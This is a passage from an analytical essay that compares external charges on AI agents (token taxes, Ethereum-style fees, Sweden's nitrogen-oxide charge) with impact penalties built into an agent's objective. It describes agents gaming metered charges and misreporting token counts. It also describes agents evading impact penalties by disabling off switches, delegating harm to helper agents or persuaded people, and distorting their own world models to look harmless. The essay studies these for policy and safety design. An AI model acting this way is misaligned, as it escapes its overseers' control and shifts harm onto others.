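| Nitrogen oxides (tons) | 15,305 | 13,590 | 11,453 |
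| Kilograms per megawatt-hour | 0.409 | 0.205 | 0.176 |

Total emissions fell by only a quarter, but the charge covered more than twice as many plants by the end. Much of the improvement came in the first three years, and emissions per megawatt-hour have hardly changed since 2014.

Swedish industry's emissions from burning fuel have halved since 1990, while its emissions from industrial processes, which are exempt from the charge, have fallen by about 18%. Naturvårdsverket attributes the difference to the lack of a similar incentive to cut process emissions. That probably overstates the charge's effect, because the government exempted some industries on the grounds that they couldn't cut emissions at a reasonable cost.

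In the first five years, measurement cost 140,000 to 193,000 kronor per plant per year, about a fifth of the total cost of the charge. Small plants are exempt from the charge because of this expense. Another 23% of the total cost came from other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide and ammonia, which some methods of cutting nitrogen oxides increase. The figure is rough, but it means that even with good meters, plants still shifted some of the harm to pollutants that weren't charged.

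The equivalent for the search index would be to time each query on the server and charge for the delay it causes. Packing ten questions into one query would then save money only if it saved computing, but crawling would still be free. Sweden's refund would also be hard to copy, because it depends on all the plants having one measurable output. If operators got refunds for each answer their agents gave, they could split one answer into ten.

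Stronger optimization helps when the charge is levied on a measure that matches the harm. In 1996, Swedish pulp and paper plants emitted 336 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, but by one estimate, 250 would have been cheapest for them. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that these companies had more pressing concerns than boiler efficiency. An agent that compared every option would have cut both costs and pollution.

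### A separate price for each resource

Where nobody can meter the harm, a regulator can charge for more of the activities that cause it. Ethereum's single gas price couldn't correct the relative charges for computation, storage and data. Diamandis, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Multidimensional Blockchain Fee Markets*, give each resource its own price and its own target for use. After every block, each price changes by the rule

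new price = old price + η × (use − target),

with a minimum of zero. The constant η sets how fast the price moves. If η is 0.01 and the target is 10 units, a block that uses 14 units raises the price by 0.04, and one that uses 7 lowers it by 0.03. The price settles when use matches the target, and nobody has to know what the resource is worth to users. If attackers crowd onto an underpriced operation, its price rises until they stop, provided the system meters that operation separately.

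Diamandis and colleagues compared separate prices with a single price in a small simulation of two resources. With separate prices, use stayed closer to the targets and more transactions fitted into each block. After a burst of storage-heavy transactions, use returned smoothly to normal, whereas under the single price it kept swinging above and below the target. They call it a toy experiment, and the simulated users didn't redesign their transactions to save money.

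The rule also depends on the targets. It keeps use near whatever level the designer picks, so a target that allows too much harm makes the price too low.

Ethereum has priced one kind of data separately since March 2024. Rollups now post their records in "blobs" of about 125 kilobytes, which have their own limit and a price that adjusts after each block. *Multidimensional gas pricing* (2024) reports that using rollups became about 100 times cheaper, while the largest possible block grew only from about 1.9 to 2.6 megabytes. Cutting the old data charge to a quarter would have allowed blocks of 7.5 megabytes, which the network couldn't have handled safely. Most of the saving probably came from the extra space, which the separate limit made safe to add.

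Ethereum doubled the target from three blobs per block to six in May 2025. But when use stayed below the target, the price could fall almost to zero even though nodes still had to handle the data, so an upgrade in December 2025 set a minimum blob price linked to the gas price. The blob price does little about the rollups' trading bots, which send very little data.

Charging more than two separate prices is difficult. On Ethereum, one program can call another and limit how much gas it uses, which protects the caller if the other program misbehaves. If storage and computation had separate prices, the caller would need a limit for each, but existing programs set only one. Blobs avoid this problem because users attach them before any program runs.

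A simpler reform charges each transaction for data or computation, whichever costs more. Ethereum Improvement Proposal 7623 uses a version of this rule, which gives users a new way to save by merging transactions. Suppose Alice's transaction would cost 100 for data and 20 for computation, and Bob's would cost 10 and 80. Separately, they pay 100 + 80 = 180. If they merge their transactions, the data costs 110 and the computation costs 100, so they pay only 110. *Block-level fee markets* calls this "gas sheltering". One of the proposal's authors expects few transactions to use enough data to make it worthwhile.

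### Charging first and refunding later

A regulator can also presume that harm will occur, charge for it in advance, and repay anyone who proves they avoided it. Fullerton and Wolverton (2003), in *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World*, generalize this from bottle deposits. Nobody can meter litter, so shops collect a deposit τ on every bottle and repay it when the bottle comes back. If people buy q bottles, return c and litter the other d, they pay

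τq − τc = τd,

exactly as if each littered bottle carried a tax of τ. Hiding the litter saves nothing, because the buyer has already paid for it.

Sweden uses a similar presumption to encourage plants to keep their emission meters running. Under the *Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (1990), a plant whose approved meter fails may declare emissions at 1.5 times the level it measured in comparable conditions, for up to 1,440 hours a year. Beyond that, or without an approved meter, it is charged as if it emitted 0.25 grams per megajoule of fuel. This equals 0.9 kilograms per megawatt-hour of fuel, about five times the average that plants emitted per megawatt-hour of useful energy in 2024. A Swedish plant would therefore usually lose money by skipping a measurement, whereas US agencies could gain by skipping an air-quality reading on a high-pollution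 day.

Someone still has to check the proof. According to the Swedish EPA's *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*, accredited laboratories test each plant's meter at least once a year, and the agency audits plants and can correct charges up to six years back. In 2024, the agency found 19 plants that hadn't met all the measurement rules, mostly because of gaps in their monthly checks.

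When some choices do more harm than others, Fullerton and Wolverton would set the deposit at the largest harm and refund the difference for each less harmful choice. In the search example, an operator would pay a 6-cent deposit for every web page its agent uses, because a crawl does 6 cents of harm. If the operator showed that the page came from the index, it would get 2 cents back, since a request to the index does 4 cents of harm. If the agent reused a page it already had, the operator would get all 6 cents back.

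This repair works only if the regulator can count the pages an agent uses, and the operator could understate that number. The agent might also crawl a page and then send the index a request just to get a receipt. The operator would then pay 4 cents instead of 6, while the harm would rise from 6 cents to 10. Fullerton and Wolverton warn that a generous refund may lead people to steal waste or create it, much as Ethereum's refunds led people to store junk. They also note that a deposit paid at purchase can't reflect harm that depends on when or where someone later uses the product.

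### Standard rates and audits

For a tax on tokens, the main risk is that AI companies will misreport the count. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies, which run the models on their servers, check it in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the declared tokens with its own logs.
2. If it can't verify them, the AI company pays a standard rate based on the average number of tokens for that type of model.
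3. If that also fails, auditors examine how the model generated the text.

Irwin and colleagues call the first two stages "unsolved problems". Outside checks can't yet reliably count hidden reasoning tokens or detect when a company has substituted a cheaper model. For now, they say, the tax would need the third stage, which is harder to write into law because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

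The standard rate follows the example of Norway, which taxes oil companies using official reference prices instead of the prices they report. This method suits oil because similar oil trades on an open market. The number of tokens an AI model needs varies much more, since one question may take a line to answer and another hours of work.

A standard rate also turns the token tax into a charge per answer. If the company owes tax on 1,000 tokens for every answer, however many it actually uses, it has no reason to misreport tokens, but the tax gives it no reason to use fewer. The company can still lower its tax by putting more into each answer and giving fewer of them.

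Irwin and colleagues would apply the standard rate only when a company's declared average falls below a threshold. Suppose the standard is 1,000 tokens per answer and the threshold is 800. A company that uses 1,500 can declare 800 and hide 47% of its tokens, while an efficient company that uses 600 has to pay for 1,000. Sweden avoids this by setting its default well above normal emissions, so most plants gain from measuring accurately.

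The audits also miss companies that run models on their own servers. Irwin and colleagues suggest a worldwide register of advanced chips and hardware that can verify how companies use them, but both need more research. Their proposal would also exempt business-to-business sales and AI companies with revenue below a threshold. These exemptions would reduce the tax burden but give companies a reason to relabel sales or split into smaller firms.

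### Keeping the measure secret

An undisclosed measure is harder to game. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker with two tasks who alone knows which one is easier. If the employer announces how it will reward each task, the worker concentrates too much on the easier one. If the worker doesn't know which task will earn more, neglecting either is risky, so a risk-averse worker divides their effort more evenly. Keeping the rewards hidden sometimes works better than any transparent scheme, although the worker bears more risk.

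A large operator may not be risk-averse enough for this to work. Suppose a coin toss at the end of the month decides whether the operator pays 10 cents per request or 10 cents per crawl. An operator that cares only about its average bill will treat each request and each crawl as costing 5 cents, so a published charge of 5 cents on both would have the same effect.

Secret rates are also easy to work out if they stay the same. If 100 requests and 50 crawls cost 700 cents one month, and 100 requests and 100 crawls cost 1,000 cents the next, a crawl costs 6 cents and a request costs 4. Until the operator works out the rates, it can't use the charge to decide which requests are worth making.

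Measuring at secret times is more promising, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Plants could pollute between the readings of US air monitors because they knew the schedule. If a regulator can count crawls on only one day in six, it can pick the day at random and charge 36 cents per crawl on that day. The expected charge is then 6 cents per crawl on every day, as long as the agent can't tell when someone is counting.

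### A lower rate or another meter

A regulator that can't improve the base can still lower the rate, which limits the damage from avoidance but doesn't stop it. In the original search example, where half of the requests turn into crawls, the best charge is 1 cent, which produces a net gain of 50 cents. The regulator doesn't have to set the rate exactly, since a charge of half a cent still produces a net gain of 37.5 cents and any charge below 2 cents produces some gain. These gains are small compared with what a full charge would achieve without diversion.

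Charging for crawls as well recovers more of the benefit. If each crawl costs t₂, the operator already pays for that part of its harm, and the best charge on requests becomes

t₁ = f₁ − d(f₂ − t₂).

With a diversion ratio of d = 0.5, the best charge on requests rises from 1 cent when crawls are free to 2.5 cents when they cost 3 cents. When crawls cost 6 cents, the full harm they do, the best charge on requests is again 4 cents whatever the diversion ratio is, so the regulator no longer has to estimate that ratio.

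Now suppose the agent can also download copies of pages from a volunteer-run archive. Nobody charges for these downloads, and each does 5 cents of harm. If the new charge makes the agent give up 100 crawls and add 60 downloads, harm falls by 600 cents at the websites and rises by 300 at the archive. The best charge on crawls is then 6 − 0.6 × 5 = 3 cents. If the agent also directly replaces one in five of the requests it gives up with a download, the best charge on requests falls to 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 cents. If each download did 12 cents of harm, any charge on crawls would increase total harm.

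A third meter would work only until the agent found a fourth, unmetered activity. Each meter also costs money to run and check, and adds a rate that may be wrong. More complicated rules can also create new ways to save, such as gas sheltering.

A few broad charges are harder to avoid than narrow ones. A charge on all the computing in a data center covers long requests, hidden reasoning and work that an operator relabels, so switching between them lowers the charge only if it reduces computing. But this charge is too low for activities whose harm has little to do with computing, such as adding false entries to a shared database. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining a token tax with one on FLOPs. A company that shortened its answers by doing more hidden computing would then pay less token tax but more FLOP tax.

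A broad base therefore seems the better starting point for electricity use and other harms that rise with computing. A separate meter is worth adding when an activity does far more harm than its computing use would suggest and its likely substitutes are less harmful. Spam and bulk crawling may qualify, but as the archive example shows, a regulator should find out where the activity would shift before charging for it.

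### How quickly the rules can change

Changing a rate is much faster than adding something new to the base. The price of blobs can change with every block, about every 12 seconds. In the 2016 attack, Ethereum took a month to raise the charges for operations it already metered. But it didn't introduce blobs until 2024, after a developer first proposed them in 2019.

Governments can take even longer to repair a charge. Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides exempts soda boilers, which burn waste from making paper pulp and produced 86% of industry's process emissions of these gases in 2023. Sweden's environmental agency, Naturvårdsverket, proposed charging them that year, and the government announced in autumn 2024 that it would do so, but they were still exempt when the agency published its results in September 2025.

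Even GitHub, which controlled its own prices, took almost a year to stop billing Copilot by the request, far longer than an operator needs to rewrite a prompt. Prices that adjust automatically can keep up when an agent switches between listed activities. If it finds an unlisted one, the price stays at zero until somebody notices and changes the rules. Naturvårdsverket can already update its measurement rules without a new law, and a legislature could likewise let an agency add activities to the list.

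## Whether a price can replace an impact penalty in the agent's objective

An impact penalty applies to any change in the world beyond what the agent's task needs, so unlike an external charge, it doesn't require a list of the activities it covers. If this worked reliably, nobody would have to foresee crawling, archive downloads or the next way agents find to avoid a charge on requests.

### How an impact penalty works

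Most proposals share a form that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) set out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*:

reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state).

Here d is the distance the world has moved from the baseline, and the weight λ is the reward the agent loses per unit of that distance.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure distance by the options an agent has lost. If the agent can get from state x to state y in N steps at best, the reachability of y from x is

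R(x; y) = γ^N,

where γ is a discount factor at or just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. A state the agent can never get to has a reachability of zero. Relative reachability compares the agent's current state s with the baseline state b and averages the losses over every state y:

d(s; b) = average of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Gains count as zero, so the agent can't make up for a lost option by creating a new one.

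Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, which are small simulated grids. In one, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The agent can push the box back from there, but it ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't exactly undo either push. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, is therefore at its maximum for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner route, because that route rules out every arrangement in which the box is somewhere else.

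Suppose the floor has 100 possible arrangements, all within reach at the start, and γ is 1. If pushing the box right puts 10 of them out of reach and pushing it into the corner puts 60 out of reach, the penalties are 0.1λ and 0.6λ. If the longer route, which pushes the box right, earns two fewer points of task reward, the agent prefers it only when 0.5λ is more than 2, so λ has to be above 4.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals in a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent gets a set of auxiliary goals that it earns nothing for pursuing. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward it could still collect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward is then

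R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. An action that lowers one to 6 and raises the other to 12 has an impact of (4 + 2)/20 = 0.3. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses about 0.2 points for taking the action.

The formula counts increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to pursue goals so that it penalizes disabling the off switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can pursue almost no goals, so disabling the switch makes it better able to pursue nearly all of them. A penalty on decreases alone would not apply to that increase.

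The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, so a random sample will usually register the damage. In one test world, five randomly generated goals were enough.

### From gridworlds to language models

Turner and colleagues compared several agents in five gridworlds, each of which tested for a different side effect:

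| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | fail | pass | pass |
| Bumping into a person | fail | pass | pass |
| Disabling the off switch | fail | fail | pass |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | pass | fail | pass |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | pass | pass | pass |

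The penalty caused that failure, since the agent with no penalty had no reason to put the vase back in danger and never did. Turner and colleagues credit their better results mostly to the choice of baseline and to counting increases. They expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with the same choices.

The agent in the last column had a perfect model of its world and could look nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. The worlds were also tiny, with five possible actions and episodes of at most 20 steps. Exact relative reachability doesn't scale much further, because it compares every pair of states, and a world with 1,000 states has a million pairs.

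Attainable utility preservation needs only one estimate per auxiliary goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

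Language-model agents have no list of possible states and no ready estimates of what they could achieve on other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead uses scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple automatic checks. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious fallback, such as deferring to a person. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's two scores. The system picks the action with the highest value to the agent after subtracting λ times the penalty.

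The weight also changes during use. After each action, the system applies the rule

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of violations that the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the steps. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, each violation raises λ by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005, so λ holds steady when one action in 20 is a violation.

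Overman and Bayati tested the method on programming tasks, where weaker overseers had to restrain a stronger agent with deliberately harmful aims, and on text-based games that record unethical choices. The violation rate came close to the chosen target in both.

This is the same kind of rule that Diamandis and colleagues use to set blockchain prices, with violations in place of resource use. It has a similar weakness, because someone has to notice each violation, just as someone has to meter each resource. The rule also limits how often violations happen, not how bad they are, because even the worst one counts as a loss of 1.

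### How an agent gets around its own penalty

The choice of baseline creates the best-documented loopholes. If the baseline is the starting state of the world, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing it. In another gridworld by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. Agents given this baseline and either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once the customer had eaten it.

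Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that problem but creates the problem with the vase. The agent earns its reward for lifting the vase off a belt that would have carried it to its destruction. The intact vase then counts as a departure from the baseline, so the agent puts it back.

Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized for a change only once. But this also removes the incentive to undo things that should be undone. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing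 baseline encourages the good kind of undoing while preventing the bad kind.

Doing nothing can also be a dangerous standard. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

An impact penalty's distance measure can misrepresent harm, just as the measured base of a charge can. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant run by an agent that earns reward for output and loses reward for each kilogram of waste. The agent picks the reaction that produces the least waste by weight, which may be the most toxic one. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because the agent either keeps the same reaction or shuts the plant down.

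An agent may also be able to act through somebody else. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) summarizes Stuart Armstrong's argument about penalties that, like attainable utility preservation, measure changes in the agent's own abilities. The agent can build a second agent that it doesn't control, and the penalty doesn't count the second agent's abilities. Persuading a person to do the work has the same effect. This doesn't directly defeat a penalty on lost abilities, since a helper can't restore what the agent has lost, but a more powerful agent can do a lot of damage without losing any of its own abilities.

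The agent also estimates its impact with its own model of the world. Naiff and Goel warn that it has an incentive to distort that model so that its actions appear harmless, much as it might tamper with an external meter.

Even with a good impact measure, the penalty's weight, λ, must be set correctly. If λ is too low, the agent causes side effects, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. Designers usually start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but the range where the agent is both safe and useful can be narrow. Suppose that range is 3.1 to 3.4. A designer who starts at 10 and goes down in steps of 0.5 will test 3.5, where the agent does nothing, and then 3.0, where it does damage.

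This gets harder as agents become more capable. Almost any action has remote consequences, through the weather for example, so an agent that predicts them well will calculate a large impact for everything it does. Lindner and colleagues expect such an agent either to stop acting or, once the designer lowers λ enough to get it working, to cause harmful side effects that the penalty doesn't distinguish from harmless ones.

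### The two formulas side by side

Suppose an agent earns R for its task. A regulator charges t dollars per unit of a measured base B, and the agent treats each dollar as worth m points of reward. Let I be the measured impact. The agent then maximizes

- R − m·t·B under a price, and
- R − λ·I under a penalty.

The agent makes the same choices under the charge as under the impact penalty, whatever its task, only if m·t·B and λ·I differ only by a constant. If both are zero when the agent does nothing, they must be equal. The measured base B must then be the impact measure I, up to a change of units, and the regulator must know m to set the right charge.

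An outsider usually doesn't know m. If an agent loses one point for each cent it spends, it loses 4 points when it pays a charge of 4 cents for a request. If the developer then doubles the reward for finishing tasks but leaves the cost term alone, the charge has half its former influence. An impact penalty has the same problem. Turner and colleagues prove that a developer who multiplies the task reward by a number must multiply λ by the same number to keep the agent's behavior unchanged. The developer knows when the reward has been rescaled, but the regulator sees only that requests have gone up.

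Operators partly correct for this because they pay the agent's bills, so they have a reason to include money in its objective but no comparable reason to include impact.

Lindner and colleagues also describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier. For a suitable λ, the agent behaves as if it faced a fixed limit on its total impact. Economists call such a multiplier the shadow price of the limit. In that sense, an impact penalty is an internal price. It differs from an external price in what it is levied on and who sets it.

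Neither a price nor an impact penalty is levied on harm itself. Attainable utility preservation, for example, measures changes in the agent's own ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. If the agent's web crawling slows down a website for human readers, and none of those goals involve that website, its measured impact may be close to zero.

Suppose an agent can finish a job with ten requests, or with two if it deletes a colleague's files to make room for a local copy of the data. At 4 cents per request, it pays 40 cents or 8 cents, so it deletes the files. An agent with an impact penalty would probably send ten requests, because deleting the files would leave it unable to pursue any goal that involves them, and the penalty counts that loss. But the penalty may not count the delay those requests cause for other users, which is the harm the charge was designed to address.

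### Many agents, other people's agents and later changes

An impact penalty works best on harms like the deleted files, because nobody has to list them in advance. It works much worse when the harm comes from many agents acting at once.

Suppose a server fails if it receives more than 1,000 requests in a minute, and 1,500 agents each send one. Each agent measures its impact by comparing sending its request with doing nothing. The other 1,499 requests would bring the server down anyway, so each agent correctly calculates that its own impact is zero, even though the requests together make the server fail.

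A charge equal to the harm of one more request would fail for the same reason, because the 1,500th request adds no damage. The server's owner can instead raise the fee until fewer than 1,000 requests arrive, without knowing anything about the agents' objectives.

A fee becomes risky if agents respond very sharply to it. If a fee of 5 cents brings 950 requests and a fee of 4.9 cents brings 1,400, a slight error in the fee would crash the server, and a cap on requests would be safer. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, credit Martin Weitzman's 1974 work for the general point that a regulator should set the quantity when small errors in a price cause large and harmful swings in quantity.

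A price also applies to other people's agents, whereas each operator would have to install a penalty voluntarily. Tomašev and colleagues see a risk that careful agents would lose business to careless ones, because safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive. They propose safety certificates that would let certified agents charge more. If checks add 2 cents to the cost of a task, customers would have to pay at least 2 cents more for a certified agent, which they may not do when the harm falls on somebody else.

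A price is also usually easier to revise. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the market automatically raise transaction costs for agents whose activity suddenly speeds up. Changing a penalty that was trained into a model requires retraining the model and replacing every copy. Overman and Bayati's method makes a penalty easier to revise. It applies the penalty when the agent chooses an action and can change λ after each one, but it works only where the operator runs it.

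### Harm too large to pay for

A bill deters an operator only up to the amount the operator can pay. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes the case of people who cause more damage than they can pay for. Suppose an operator with $2 million can save $50,000 by letting its agent skip a safety check, and skipping it creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million. But the operator can lose at most $2 million, so its expected loss is only $2,000, and it lets the agent skip the check.

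Charging for the risk in advance would solve this. If skipping the check cost $1 million, nobody would skip it to save $50,000. But the regulator would have to observe the skipped check and estimate the chance of disaster, and at that point it might as well require the check. Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that one of the main reasons to set safety rules in advance, instead of relying on lawsuits afterward, is that injurers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause.

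Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent deposit assets as a bond before it takes on a high-consequence task. It forfeits the bond if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. In the example, the bond would have to be $50 million for the expected loss to match the saving. An operator with $2 million couldn't post that bond, so the requirement would in effect prohibit small operators from taking on the task.

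An impact penalty doesn't depend on anyone's wealth, since an agent can lose any number of points. Relative reachability also targets irreversible damage, because with γ at 1 it penalizes only changes that the agent can't reverse.

A penalty with a fixed weight discourages actions but doesn't forbid them. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent to go around a vase but to break eggs when someone asks for an omelette, so they let a large enough task reward outweigh the penalty. An agent that expected a very large reward would therefore also accept very large damage. Ruling out an action requires a hard constraint, and someone has to specify in advance what the constraint covers.

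### When the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk

Charges for risky AI systems have another weakness, even if developers can pay them. Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer who has a new algorithm and thinks it is less dangerous than the rest of society does. In the first period, the developer can release it to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. The results show more about the harm, and in the second period the developer decides whether to release or withdraw it.

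A tax equal to the actual damage works well only if everyone agrees about the odds. Say a release is worth $100 million to the developer. The regulator thinks it has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion in damage, for an expected harm of $200 million. The developer puts the chance at 1%, so it expects to pay $20 million in tax and goes ahead.

A tax of $200 million, due before the release, would stop this developer. But it is harder to use a tax to control how many people the algorithm is tested on. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it wants a larger test than the regulator does. The right tax must correct for each developer's optimism, which the regulator can't observe. Asking developers doesn't help, because they would pay less by pretending to be pessimistic. A single tax rate has to suit the average developer, so some tests will be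 too large and others too small.

In the model, the regulator does best by capping the size of the test and then approving or rejecting the release. The developers are all at least as optimistic as the regulator, so they all run the largest test allowed. A tax can match this result only if it jumps to all of a developer's revenue whenever the developer departs from the approved plan, which amounts to a ban.

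The result depends on Guerreiro and colleagues' choice to judge the best outcome by society's beliefs. The regulator shares these beliefs, and would block useful systems if they were too pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the developer can end the harm by withdrawing the algorithm in the second period. If the first test could do permanent damage, this kind of testing would be much less attractive.

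An impact penalty wouldn't settle the disagreement either. The agent calculates its impact from its own predictions, so if it underestimates a danger, it also underestimates the penalty, just as the optimistic developer underestimates its future tax bill.

### Gaps that norms fill

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a badly specified reward to an incomplete contract. No employment contract lists everything a worker should avoid. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room walks around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Laws and social norms supply the missing terms, and most people know roughly what others would object to.

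They suggest that AI systems will need a similar ability to recognize and follow norms from outside their reward. A charge adds an outside consequence only for listed actions, while a norm can also cover unlisted ones if the agent can tell that people would object to them.

A charge may also weaken a norm. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten daycare centers in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for parents who came more than ten minutes late to collect their children. Late pickups roughly doubled at those six centers, with no such rise at the other four, and stayed at the higher level after the centers dropped the fine.

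One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. They may also have inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Both explanations are more plausible for a small fine than a large one, since few parents would pay $100 to be ten minutes late.

A charge should reduce the activity it covers when an agent only minimizes cost, because such an agent has no reluctance for the charge to weaken. The daycare result is more relevant to agents that training has made reluctant to do certain things. Suppose 100 agents could crawl websites whose owners object, and 10 do it while 90 refuse. A fee of a tenth of a cent per page leads five of the 10 to stop. But if 20 of the 90 take the fee as a sign that crawling is allowed, the number of crawlers rises from 10 to 25.

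Some indirect evidence suggests that agents could respond this way. Vaid's agents copied a cheat more often when a label marked it as accepted, and a published price might have a similar effect, although those agents faced no charge. A direct test would give agents a task with a tempting shortcut, telling some that the shortcut is forbidden, others that it carries a fine, and the rest that it is available for a fee of the same size as the fine.

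The people who run the agents may respond like the parents even if the agents don't. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may treat a tax as a "moral license" and carry on, especially when the harm is irreversible. If the harm has a known cost, carrying on isn't necessarily a failure of the tax. A Pigouvian charge allows a firm to continue if it pays 4 cents for 4 cents of harm and still finds the activity worthwhile. The tax fails if the rate is too low or if people wanted the activity to stop.

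### Using a price and a penalty together

Faivre and Cen, who propose charges for AI, call taxation a complement to other kinds of regulation and don't present it as sufficient on its own. They see it as a way to influence firms while auditing and safety standards are still developing, and as a source of money to pay for that oversight.

Tomašev and colleagues give the market a larger role. Market design is the main layer of protection in their proposal, alongside minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation by outside authorities. They argue that visible transactions between agents may be easier to govern than the hidden reasoning of a single powerful system. Yet they also require every agent to be aligned individually, meaning that its own aims must be acceptable, because the market's rules work only if the agents in it are reliable enough. To align agents, they have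 in mind training methods such as learning from human feedback, and don't specifically call for impact penalties.

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a charge and an impact penalty each miss 10% of harmful actions, and the misses are unrelated, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the same trick defeats both, 10% still get past.

Some known loopholes let an agent avoid the charge or the penalty, but not both. An agent that packs ten heavy questions into one request lowers its bill, but its penalty stays the same if the impact measure registers the work those questions cause. An agent that persuades another firm's agent to do its crawling may escape its own penalty, but the other firm still pays if the charge covers crawling. If the other firm's agent works in a country without the charge, neither the charge nor the penalty covers the harm. Neither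 covers a slowdown on an uncharged website that none of the agent's auxiliary goals involve, either. A developer who wants a penalty to cover harms that the charge doesn't would have to test it on cases like these, because good results in a gridworld with one agent and no other users don't show that it can cover them.
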